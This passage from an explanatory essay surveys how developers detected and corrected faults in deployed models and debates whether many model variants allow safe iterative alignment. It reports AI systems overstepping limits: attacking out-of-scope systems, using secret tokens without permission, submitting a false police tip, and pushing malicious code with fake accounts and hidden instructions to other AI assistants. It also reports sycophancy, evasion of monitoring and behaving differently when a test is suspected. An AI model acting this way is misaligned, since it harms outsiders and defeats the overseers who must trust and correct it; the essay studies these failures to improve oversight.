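Several effects grew with model size in the range that researchers tested. Filtering removed more of the target ability from larger models, and the preference for "Freedom" or "Love" generally grew stronger in larger Llama and Gemma models. The harmful-command flaw survived in 13.1 percent of tests at 0.6 billion weights, 51.9 percent at 1.7 billion and 92.7 percent at 4 billion. If these trends continue, pretraining will have more lasting effects in commercial models than in the small ones. But commercial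 models go through far more post-training, and only the agent experiment included any reinforcement learning. More capable models may also make better use of information that a filter kept out of their training. O'Brien, who led the pretraining work on the biology models, expects aggressive filtering to work for a time but not to keep working as models become more capable.

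## How developers have corrected models already in use

In most of the experiments above, researchers knew which fault they were looking for. A company with a released model first has to discover the fault, then correct it while people keep using the product. It can reword the system prompt, restore an earlier variant (a rollback), retrain the model or replace it. The table compares four cases from 2025 and 2026. Most public information about them comes from the companies that made the models.

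| | GPT-4o, April 2025 | Grok, July 2025 | Claude on real websites, 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | Flattered users and encouraged rash decisions | Posted antisemitic comments | Worked around restrictions; sent police a false tip | Attacked systems outside its assignment |
| How it came to light | OpenAI's monitoring and users' complaints | Users of X saw the posts | Anthropic's review of its own tests and internal use | A real incident, then a test that measured the fault |
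| Time to notice | About 3 days | Less than 16 hours, by xAI's account | Up to 81 days for the police tip | Unknown |
| Lever | System prompt, then rollback | Shutdown, then system prompt and surrounding code | No live web access in tests; changes to training | A new model |
| Time to fix | About 2 days | Shutdown within the same 16 hours; new prompt later | Training changes still under way in October | Unknown |
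| Same base? | Almost certainly | Probably | Unclear for the training changes | No, the pretraining data changed |

### GPT-4o's flattering update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company released five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o in ChatGPT during the model's first year, each with new post-training. An update that it began releasing on April 24, 2025, made the model much more sycophantic. The model flattered users, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT replied with lines celebrating hunger.

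OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately, had combined to make the model more sycophantic. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores responses on several signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The update included fresher data, changes to memory and a new signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

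Suppose, for example, that an honest answer earns 0.14 more reward than a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.06. Any one change alone still leaves the honest answer ahead by 0.08, so testing each change separately finds nothing wrong. With all three, the honest answer falls behind by 0.04, and reinforcement learning makes flattery more common.

OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. Its automated behavior tests generally gave good results, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Its safety tests focused mostly on harm by malicious users. The small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but that trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that had helped cause the problem, so it was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released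 it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday, after two days of monitoring its ChatGPT model update, OpenAI saw that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, then began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours, and the whole episode lasted about five days. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) covers the public criticism surrounding the rollback.

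OpenAI could act this quickly because it still had the earlier variant, which needed no new training. It also didn't need to know which change had caused the sycophancy. OpenAI first blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, in a statement quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), and gave a fuller explanation days after the rollback. But a rollback also removes any improvements in the update, and it can only restore the earlier variant's behavior. OpenAI had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before April, so the restored version was probably sycophantic to some degree too.

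### Grok's instructions

xAI's chatbot Grok replies to posts on the social network X, where anyone can see its mistakes. In July 2025 it posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, traces this partly to the July 4 weekend, when xAI added an instruction to Grok's public system prompt not to avoid politically incorrect claims. According to eWeek, the instruction applied only to well-substantiated claims, xAI made several edits between Sunday and Tuesday, and the offensive posts seem to have started after them.

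xAI gave a slightly different account, reported in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an update to other code accidentally brought back old instructions that changed how Grok interpreted users' posts. They led Grok to mirror the tone of the posts it was answering, even extremist ones, as The Decoder explains. xAI disabled the chatbot on X after 16 hours, removed the instructions, reworked the surrounding system and published the new prompt. If the weekend edits also contributed, the fault may have lasted longer than 16 hours. xAI credited users of X with helping it find the problem quickly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025).

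In both accounts, a few sentences of instructions caused or triggered the behavior, and removing them was a large part of the fix. xAI could do this without retraining the model. However, the model must already have been capable of writing such posts, and deleting an instruction leaves that capability in the weights. Elon Musk, xAI's owner, said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". This compliance is a disposition of the finished model, and other instructions or a determined user might bring out the same behavior. Czopek also thinks that Grok's training and the material it draws on probably contributed.

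Another fault in the same month came from an inference Grok 4 made about itself, not from a stray instruction. When users asked for its opinion on a controversial subject, it inferred that it should agree with xAI or Musk, and searched X for Musk's opinions. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that xAI changed the system prompt again to stop this. Because the inference probably came from the model's training, xAI may have to keep such an instruction for as long as it uses that model.

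System prompts have an advantage over weights because people can read them. In February 2025, users found a line in Grok's public prompt telling it to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI's chief engineer, Babuschkin, told users the company had reverted the change as soon as they pointed it out. The users could find the cause in the text instead of inferring it from Grok's answers. Publishing the prompt would have helped less in July if, as xAI said, the old instructions came in through other code.

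### Claude's actions on real websites

The faults in the next case were harder to see because they happened while Claude was working through tools, during Anthropic's own tests and internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four kinds:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
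- getting around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to avoid limits on the tool that fetches web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. It describes most of the behavior as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given.

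In the best-known case, Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On July 18, 2026, the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website for tips about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about one of them. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators. Anthropic notified them on October 7, 81 days after the model submitted the form, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That period includes the time Anthropic took to find the incident and then report it.

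Haiku 4.5 was also one of the models that Anthropic had trained on near-copies of its blackmail tests. Anthropic has reported substantial progress on those tests, but the police form, unlike the tests, involved no threat and nothing to gain. A low blackmail rate would therefore have been weak evidence of how the model would handle the form.

*Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's immediate remedy was to remove live web access from all its internal tests. This prevents the same kind of accident in those tests but does not change the model's tendency to work around restrictions. It may also make that tendency harder to study, because a simulated website can differ from a real one in ways that a model can detect. Anthropic was also changing its training to make such behavior less likely. Testing later models will show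 how well that worked, but only if the new tests can detect the behavior.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's case involved a similar but more serious fault. Some of its models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in an incident that centered on difficult cybersecurity problems. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model stuck on such a problem would attack something it had no permission to touch.

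The problems come from ExploitGym, an academic benchmark in which a model proves it has broken into a target by retrieving hidden text. OpenAI picked some of the hardest problems and planted another hidden text in a nearby service outside the assignment, such as an internal store of software packages. Breaking into that service took real effort but was easier than solving the assigned problem. A well-behaved model should leave that service alone, no matter how often its legitimate attempts fail.

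OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48 percent of the time and Astra 0 percent, when both were tested without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives rates of 55.4 percent for Sol at maximum reasoning effort and 0 percent for Astra, which solved 1.3 percent of the assigned problems honestly. OpenAI's training penalized cheating and unauthorized actions in other tasks but included no tasks built to resemble this test, so the result is some evidence of a general improvement.

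#### Why the result doesn't isolate post-training

Astra was not just Sol with different post-training. OpenAI attributes its improved alignment to changes ranging from "the composition of our pre-training data to our grading during reinforcement learning". To separate these causes, it would need results for four models:

| | Sol's post-training | Astra's post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Sol's pretraining | 48% | No published result |
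| Astra's pretraining | No published result | 0% |

If the empty cell for Sol's base with Astra's post-training were also 0 percent, post-training alone would be enough to correct the fault. If it were 40 percent, most of the improvement would depend on the new pretraining. The two changes might also work only in combination, as the documents and example conversations did in some of the model spec experiments. Itzhak and colleagues filled in this kind of table for small models by swapping the fine-tuning data, but doing so for a model like Astra could require repeating a very expensive stage of reinforcement learning.

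OpenAI's other results do allow a comparison between replacing Sol and adding protections around it.

| Test | Sol alone | Sol with added protection | Astra alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful or unauthorized outcomes in simulated office work | 18.8% | 8.0%, with instructions on when to ask the user first | 3.4% |
| Safety failures when operating a computer | 22.0% | 4.3%, with a second model reviewing its actions | 2.4% |

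In the first test, the added instructions produced about 70 percent of the improvement that Astra did. In the second, the reviewing model produced about 90 percent of Astra's improvement. Neither required a new version of Sol, but these protections don't change the model's underlying disposition. In a separate test, OpenAI had the reviewer reject an action. At maximum effort, Sol tried to get around the decision in 5 percent of trials, usually by repeating a similar command, while Astra never did.

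#### How far the improvement extends

Astra's score of zero applies to only one kind of temptation. After cases in which models had attacked real open-source software projects, the UK AI Security Institute gave Astra different cybersecurity tasks in simulations where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 trials, so it still had the tendency that OpenAI wanted to correct. When the instructions ruled out using the internet more clearly, it did so in 2 of 500 trials. Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, and the institute does not yet know how much this affected Astra's actions.

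The improvement was also smaller in OpenAI's most realistic comparison. The company took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, and had each model produce the next turn. Its monitor found serious misbehavior, such as deleting data without approval, in 73 of Sol's responses and 34 of Astra's, a reduction of 53 percent. In one of the 34, the user had asked why notifications were arriving twice, and Astra found a service's secret access token and used it to read Slack messages without permission. Across the whole set, Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol.

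Replacing the model also changed properties that OpenAI did not want to change. Astra's written reasoning gives monitors less evidence of misbehavior than Sol's does. In tests, Astra sometimes evaded monitoring when OpenAI instructed it to. OpenAI found that Astra's control over its written reasoning increased during reinforcement learning but has not identified the cause.

### Detection time

A fast correction helps little if nobody notices the fault. Suppose a developer takes D days to notice each fault and C days to correct it, and handles one at a time. It can then make at most

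corrections per year = 365 ÷ (D + C)

With GPT-4o's figures of roughly three days to find a fault and two to correct it, a developer could make 73 corrections a year. If each fault instead took 81 days to come to light, as long as the tip took to reach the police, and a week to correct, the developer could make about four. Shortening the correction to one day would still allow only about four. More computing power mainly shortens the correction time, C, so it helps little with faults that take months to find.

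How quickly people notice a fault depends on who can see it. Users could see GPT-4o's flattery in ordinary conversations, and anyone could read Grok's public posts. When an agent acts on a website, its user may not recognize any trace of the action, and the website's owner may mistake it for spam. The developer may have a complete record of the action but not know which of its millions of records to read.

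Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests made by the same outside partner. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. An automated search of about 141,000 transcripts led Anthropic to three of the incidents, which it disclosed in July. In August, while collecting material for METR, Anthropic discovered that the search had missed a set of transcripts. Those transcripts contained the fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January.

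Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which left 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Anthropic could run this search because it now knew what to look for. The search could miss faults that left no sign of internet access or that Claude did not recognize as faults.

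Published cases make developers seem quicker to correct their models than they are, because they include only faults that someone noticed, and obvious faults are usually noticed first. If a model had 20 obvious faults and 80 hidden ones, and its developer corrected each obvious fault within a week, the published record would include 20 quick corrections and omit the 80 hidden faults.

Testing can find some hidden faults before users do, but a clean result only limits how common a fault can be. If n independent trials show no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about

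3 ÷ n

with 95 percent confidence. OpenAI's monitor found no response from Astra that seemed to be part of a broader misaligned plan in the 54,218 Codex tasks. By this rule, the true rate could be as high as one in 18,000. At ten million such tasks a day, that would still allow about 550 cases a day. The rule also assumes that the monitor would recognize such a plan, and that the model behaves in the test as it does in normal use.

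Astra's awareness of being tested makes the last assumption doubtful. Its reasoning mentioned a possible test in 9.6 percent of the simulated Codex tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol and 0.76 percent in the original records, which came from several models. In separate tests by Apollo Research, the rate was 50.6 percent at maximum effort, and Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. OpenAI tried to correct for this in its Codex comparison by excluding tasks in which either model mentioned being tested. Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious violations than Sol, but this method removes only the cases in which a model states its suspicion.

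## Whether many variants count as many chances to correct a mistake

In each of the cases above, the developer survived the fault, learned about it and could return to an earlier model or make a new one. Some researchers expect the same for much more capable systems. They think a base model that can yield fifty variants gives its developer something like fifty chances to get the behavior right. Others think nearly all of these chances are practice, and the one that counts comes when a model could take control from its developers if it tried.

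### Testing, changing and testing again

Optimists such as Belrose and Pope (2023), who put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 percent in the essay *AI is easy to control*, start from how easy it is to experiment on a language model. A developer can read and adjust every weight in a model, place it in many simulated situations, and compare its behavior with and without a given change. The developer can also reset the model's memory before each trial, which psychologists cannot do with people. Belrose and Pope write that this makes the experiments "perfectly reproducible", in a passage that Byrnes (2023) quotes in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*.

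Belrose and Pope also argue that training tends to remove secret plans. Gradient descent adjusts a network's weights to improve performance, so if part of the network is working on a plot against the developers, training can repurpose that part for the task. The argument assumes that the plot reduces the model's performance somewhat. A plan that activates only after a rare cue barely affects performance the rest of the time, which may be why some of the planted flaws described earlier survived post-training. Byrnes, who studies AI that would learn more like brains do, objects that people can keep a secret desire for years without their brains overwriting it. But Byrnes finds much of the optimistic case plausible for AI trained like current language models.

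Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, recounts in *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) being nervous early in 2025 about the first models trained heavily with reinforcement learning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on coding tests, o3 often lied, and early snapshots of Claude Opus 4 had record rates of deception. From May to November, Anthropic's models became much better aligned with each release, and OpenAI's and Google's models improved too. Leike relies mainly on automated auditing, in which researchers give an auditing model a scenario to investigate, it tries to draw the target model into misbehaving, and another model judges the transcript. Leike calls this very imperfect but the best measure available.

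Leike thinks the most important lesson is that simple corrections work. Adding some example responses, reinforcement learning prompts and reward model data reduced agentic misalignment to essentially zero, starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is weaker evidence than the audit results, because Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on near-copies of the test. Outside testers also had some reassuring results. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four leading models work as coding assistants in an AI company and found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research.

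Leike accepts that today's methods depend on people being able to read and understand what a model does. Once they can't, improving a model would be like raising its score on a test that nobody can inspect or fully trust. Leike argues that developers only need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it; they don't have to align a superintelligence themselves. They can check the model's work because alignment research is their own field, and they will reach such a model through a series of small improvements to existing ones, with a chance to correct mistakes at each step.

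### The attempt that nobody can repeat

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that everything developers learn before an AI can defeat humanity comes from systems too weak to do so, and that developers' methods must then work the first time on a system that is strong enough. They compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test for years on the ground but cannot bring back for repairs after launch. Soares made the same objection to Belrose and Pope in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* (2023), where he argued that first scientific theories often fail when tested this way, and that after such a failure nobody would be left to "thumbs-down, retrain, and try again".

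Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, agrees with the optimists that trial and error would probably be enough if it worked. Engineers try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. A sudden jump in capability or a deliberately deceptive model would break this cycle, but Wentworth thinks more ordinary problems could too.

In one of Wentworth's examples, a software executive pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop their programs from reporting errors, so the dashboard improves while the software fails silently. Wentworth thinks that training on human approval similarly fixes some of the problems people notice and makes the remaining ones harder to notice, even if the model doesn't intend to hide anything.

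Another example is leaded gasoline, which made engines run more smoothly. No laboratory test would have revealed its harm, which took decades of widespread use to appear. A developer in that position could test a hundred variants and choose the best without measuring the harm. Wentworth considers the objection that organizations have always hidden problems from themselves and humanity has survived, and replies that wiping out everyone was hard with twentieth-century technology.

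Researchers can hold this view and still think well of current models. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, considers most of them "pretty well aligned" and expects the hard part to come with systems more capable than the people who check them. In the *Appendices* (2022) to an essay on AI takeover, Cotra expects a takeover eventually if developers keep scaling up training on human feedback and automated rewards, even if they test for unintended behavior and train it away.

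Both sides therefore accept that developers can make and test many variants, and that doing so corrects many faults. They disagree about whether a model's behavior in tests, where its developers would survive a failure, can predict its behavior in a situation where they would not. Leike thinks it can, as long as capability grows in steps small enough for researchers to follow. Yudkowsky and Soares think it cannot, because the tests don't give the model a real opportunity to take control. More variants would not settle the disagreement, since developers would test all of them under the same safe conditions.

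Marks, who later helped write the persona selection paper, raised a similar point in the comments on Byrnes's post. Marks asked Belrose and Pope for a better reason than a feeling that iterative design should work to expect that each generation of AI could help align the next. In the same thread, Belrose denied that their argument applies only to language models and said it covers nearly any system whose developers can optimize its internals directly. That would extend the optimists' case to new kinds of AI, but it does not provide the reason Marks asked for.

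### What the number of variants does not change

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose each variant has a 30 percent chance of a hidden flaw. The developer has a test that catches 80 percent of flawed variants and never fails a sound one. Out of 100 variants, 70 are sound and pass, 24 are flawed and fail, and 6 are flawed but pass.

| What the developer does | Calculation | Chance that the released variant is flawed |
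|---|---|---|
| Releases a variant untested | 0.30 | 30% |
| Discards failures and draws independent variants until one passes | 0.06 ÷ (0.70 + 0.06) | 7.9% |
| Retrains failures until they pass, when half the repairs only hide the flaw | 0.06 + 0.24 × 0.5 | 18% |
| Draws variants until one passes, when the flaw comes from the shared base | 0.30 | 30% |

In the last row, there is a 30 percent chance that the base is flawed, in which case all its variants are flawed too. Each flawed variant has a 20 percent chance of passing the test, so the developer needs five tries on average to get a pass. A developer who keeps trying will eventually get one, so the test delays the release without making it safer.

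These calculations do not include the number of variants a developer can make. Being able to make many is a considerable advantage, because the developer can discard variants that fail instead of retraining them to repair the flaw. In this example, retraining is better than discarding only if fewer than about 8 percent of the repairs hide the flaw. But once there are enough variants for one to pass, making more does not lower the risk. The risk depends on how good the test is, whether flaws occur independently, and whether repairs remove a flaw or hide it.

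Whether 7.9 percent is acceptable depends on what happens next. For a chatbot that its developer can restore to an earlier version, it may be. If ten successive models each had an independent 7.9 percent chance of causing a disaster that nobody could reverse, the chance of at least one disaster would be

1 − (1 − 0.079)^10 ≈ 56 percent

So the optimists need either a much better test or good reason to think there would still be time to correct a flaw in one of these models.

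### Shared failures

The experiments on pretraining suggest that the flaws of real variants are partly shared and partly independent. Itzhak and colleagues found that models from the same base had similar biases, though biases also overlapped a lot between the two bases. The 100 BERT models, however, differed widely on difficult cases despite identical training data.

Models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If they chose randomly among the wrong answers to a four-option question, they would agree a third of the time. Models from the same provider or with the same architecture were more alike, but larger and more accurate models had highly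 correlated errors even when they shared neither. A developer who replaces the base model may therefore get some of the same faults again. However, these are errors on questions with known answers, and two models could share them without having the same dispositions.

Shared errors also affect the tests, because a language model often does the grading. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that models used as judges give higher scores to models that make mistakes similar to their own. It also found that models' mistakes become more alike as capability rises. If an auditor shares a blind spot with the model it audits, it will miss the same flaws every time rather than a random share of them, and testing another variant will not reveal them.

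A reader of Leike's essay applies this to the plan for automated alignment research. Human science corrects itself partly because separate groups make different mistakes and criticize each other. If copies of one model, or a few close relatives, do most of the research, they may all make the same subtle misjudgment. People could not easily check for it, because researchers make small judgments at every stage, such as which results to plot and which patterns to report. The reader considers this risk of shared error a bigger obstacle than whether a model's research judgment is good enough on average.

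### The AI Security Institute incident

In July 2026, six months after Leike's essay, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models had acted against real people during its cybersecurity tests. The test conditions were deliberately permissive, with access to the open internet and some safety filters turned off, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond that assignment in ways that affected real people and organizations.

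In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to reach its target through an unrelated open-source project. It submitted a malicious change to the project's code, created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into approving it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. AISI (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were part of the exercise.

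To test whether this was an honest mistake, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the run from just before the model submitted the code. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their working history with a summary, and the researchers added facts to this summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tools. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would be harmful and outside its assignment.

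After about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be both. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every trial they observed, even with 16 additions. When they also added a section with the words "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 trials. Its answers therefore predicted its actions poorly, as with the ship dispatcher that praised its charter and then violated it. A developer who screened variants only by asking them questions would have approved this one.

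The model's reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated were often invalid. For instance, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, but a human programmer who uses Claude would have the same file. Every clearly invalid justification that the researchers counted supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would let the model continue. They call this a form of "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to finish the task. Such reasoning also makes the fault harder to detect. In a similar incident at Anthropic, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behavior, because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate.

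#### The same temptation in other models

The researchers then built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and a model could attack an outsider instead. They measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to that outsider.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
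| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the assignment |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the assignment |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the assignment |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the assignment |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the assignment |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Two models scored zero, apparently for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because it considered an attack wrong or outside its assignment. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it encountered or expected obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. Good behavior that depends on obstacles may disappear in a more capable model. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why attack rates rose from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, and from GPT-5.5 to Sol and Astra.

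This supports the pessimists' claim that a weak model's test results can be misleading about a stronger one. It also interrupts the steady improvement Leike described in January. But the institute noticed the fault, and Anthropic's next models did much better. The fall from 60 to 0.3 percent between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 would be strong evidence that a new variant can correct a serious fault, if the two models share a base and Mythos 5.1 would behave the same way outside a test.

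### Fewer faults or fewer detected faults

The second of those conditions is in doubt. While working on the challenges, Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2 percent of runs, and when asked afterwards, it identified the purpose in 45 percent. The newer Claude models did both much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell whether the newer models are better aligned or better at recognizing an alignment test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about which explains the improvement.

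The worked example shows why failure rates alone cannot settle the matter. Suppose that the share of variants failing the test falls by half.

| | Flawed variants | Flaws the test catches | Variants that fail | Flawed among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30% | 80% | 24% | 7.9% |
| Half as many flaws | 15% | 80% | 12% | 3.4% |
| Test half as sensitive | 30% | 40% | 12% | 20.5% |

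A developer would see 12 percent of variants fail in both of the later cases, but the variants that pass are less than half as risky as before in one case and more than twice as risky in the other.

Models can also suspect that a situation is fake without suspecting an alignment test. This can instead make the test overstate the danger, because a model may attack targets it believes are simulated but leave real ones alone. In 89 percent of these runs, Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated. Sol did so in 24 percent and the other models in under 10 percent. Even so, Astra's attacks violated its instructions whether or not the targets were real. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behavior as important evidence of misalignment, partly because Mythos 5 had wrongly dismissed real people as simulated.

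Evaluation awareness continues to grow in some models. Anthropic looks for it in models' internals during automated audits, and counts a transcript when the evidence connects the awareness to a choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the share of transcripts counted was 43 percent for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. cheema criticizes Anthropic for hardly estimating how much the awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behavior, or in which direction. Without that estimate, readers can't tell how far to discount a good audit result.

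A fault can escape correction for reasons other than awareness. Researchers who deliberately gave models hidden aims found that ordinary safety training can leave those aims in place.

### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic combines all this evidence into one judgment when it assesses its own models. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that they are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behavior everywhere without the company knowing. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training processes, an analysis of how the company trained the current models, and tests of their alignment. It rates each as showing that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

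Several moderately good arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they would fail for different reasons. For example, if three checks each miss 30 percent of bad models, only 2.7 percent get past all three when the misses are independent, but 30 percent do when the checks all miss the same models. A model that recognizes tests well could defeat more than one of Anthropic's checks at once. In its report's limitations, the company says that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, and that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

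METR reviewed this part of Anthropic's case in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

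Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as fairly lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. Their reasoning still matters for the dispute over variants. If current models are safe mainly because they are not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, their good record is weak evidence that the corrections would hold in a model that could cause one. This margin of safety also shrinks as developers make more capable models, no matter how many variants they test.

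### How the optimists can reply

Optimists can answer many of these objections with better tests. A held-out audit can expose a repair that only taught the model to pass a familiar test. In the worked example, adding a second test that independently catches 80 percent of flawed variants would reduce the flawed share of passing variants from 7.9 to 1.7 percent. If the second test missed the same flaws as the first, the share would stay at 7.9 percent.

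However, it is hard to keep an audit held out. Leike says that automated auditing has been useful in guiding Anthropic's corrections, so its results influence the next round of training. Each time a developer uses an audit to choose what to change, the next model is a little more likely to have been selected for passing it. A developer could reserve one audit for the final candidate. But if that candidate fails, the developer must either use the audit's results to fix it, after which the audit is no longer held out, or start again without knowing exactly what went wrong.

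Inspecting a model's internals may reveal problems that its answers don't show. While developing Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic found a dataset that was causing much of the model's evaluation awareness. After removing it, Anthropic got a model that was less aware of tests and also less misaligned. From this and from estimates based on the model's internals, Leike concludes that evaluation awareness explains only a small part of the improvement during 2025. This is good evidence against the suspicion that Opus 4.5 behaved well only because it recognized tests. It does not settle the question for Mythos 5.1 or Opus 5.5, later models with higher scores on a different test, and Leike does not extend the conclusion to other companies' models.

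Internal inspection could also run into Wentworth's dashboard problem. If a developer keeps retraining a model until a suspicious signal disappears, the training may remove the fault or only change how the network represents it. Inspection is more informative if the developer uses it to decide which models to discard and does not train against it directly.

A flaw that every variant shares calls for replacing the base instead of drawing more variants from it. In the worked example, the developer's mistake was to keep drawing variants from a base after its first variant had failed. Sound variants never fail that test, so one failure was enough to show that the base was flawed. Replacing the base after any failure would return the risk to 7.9 percent and require 1.3 bases on average. Testing three variants of each base, and keeping the base only if all three pass, would reduce the risk to about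 0.3 percent if the test missed flaws independently in each variant. If the variants all detect the test for the same reason, the second and third tests would not reduce the risk further.

Sound models sometimes fail real tests, so one failure would be weaker evidence than in the example. A new base trained on much the same text might have the same flaw. Midtraining is a cheaper way to change what the variants inherit, and the developer can test several such changes before paying for a new pretraining run. But the developer has to guess what is wrong with the base, and has no reason to change anything if no test has revealed the flaw.

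Many chances also help only if developers use them. Even if aligning AI were technically easy, Byrnes would expect someone to build an uncontrolled system because of competition, carelessness, or a desire to see what would happen. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, thinks the risk depends heavily on effort. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* cites his estimate that international coordination and a large investment in safety work could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7 percent. Leike is more hopeful about the technical problem, but he also warns that knowing how to solve it is not enough. The ease of changing a model's behavior also makes harmful changes easier, and Leike thinks it would be fairly easy to make an evil version of Claude that was just as capable.
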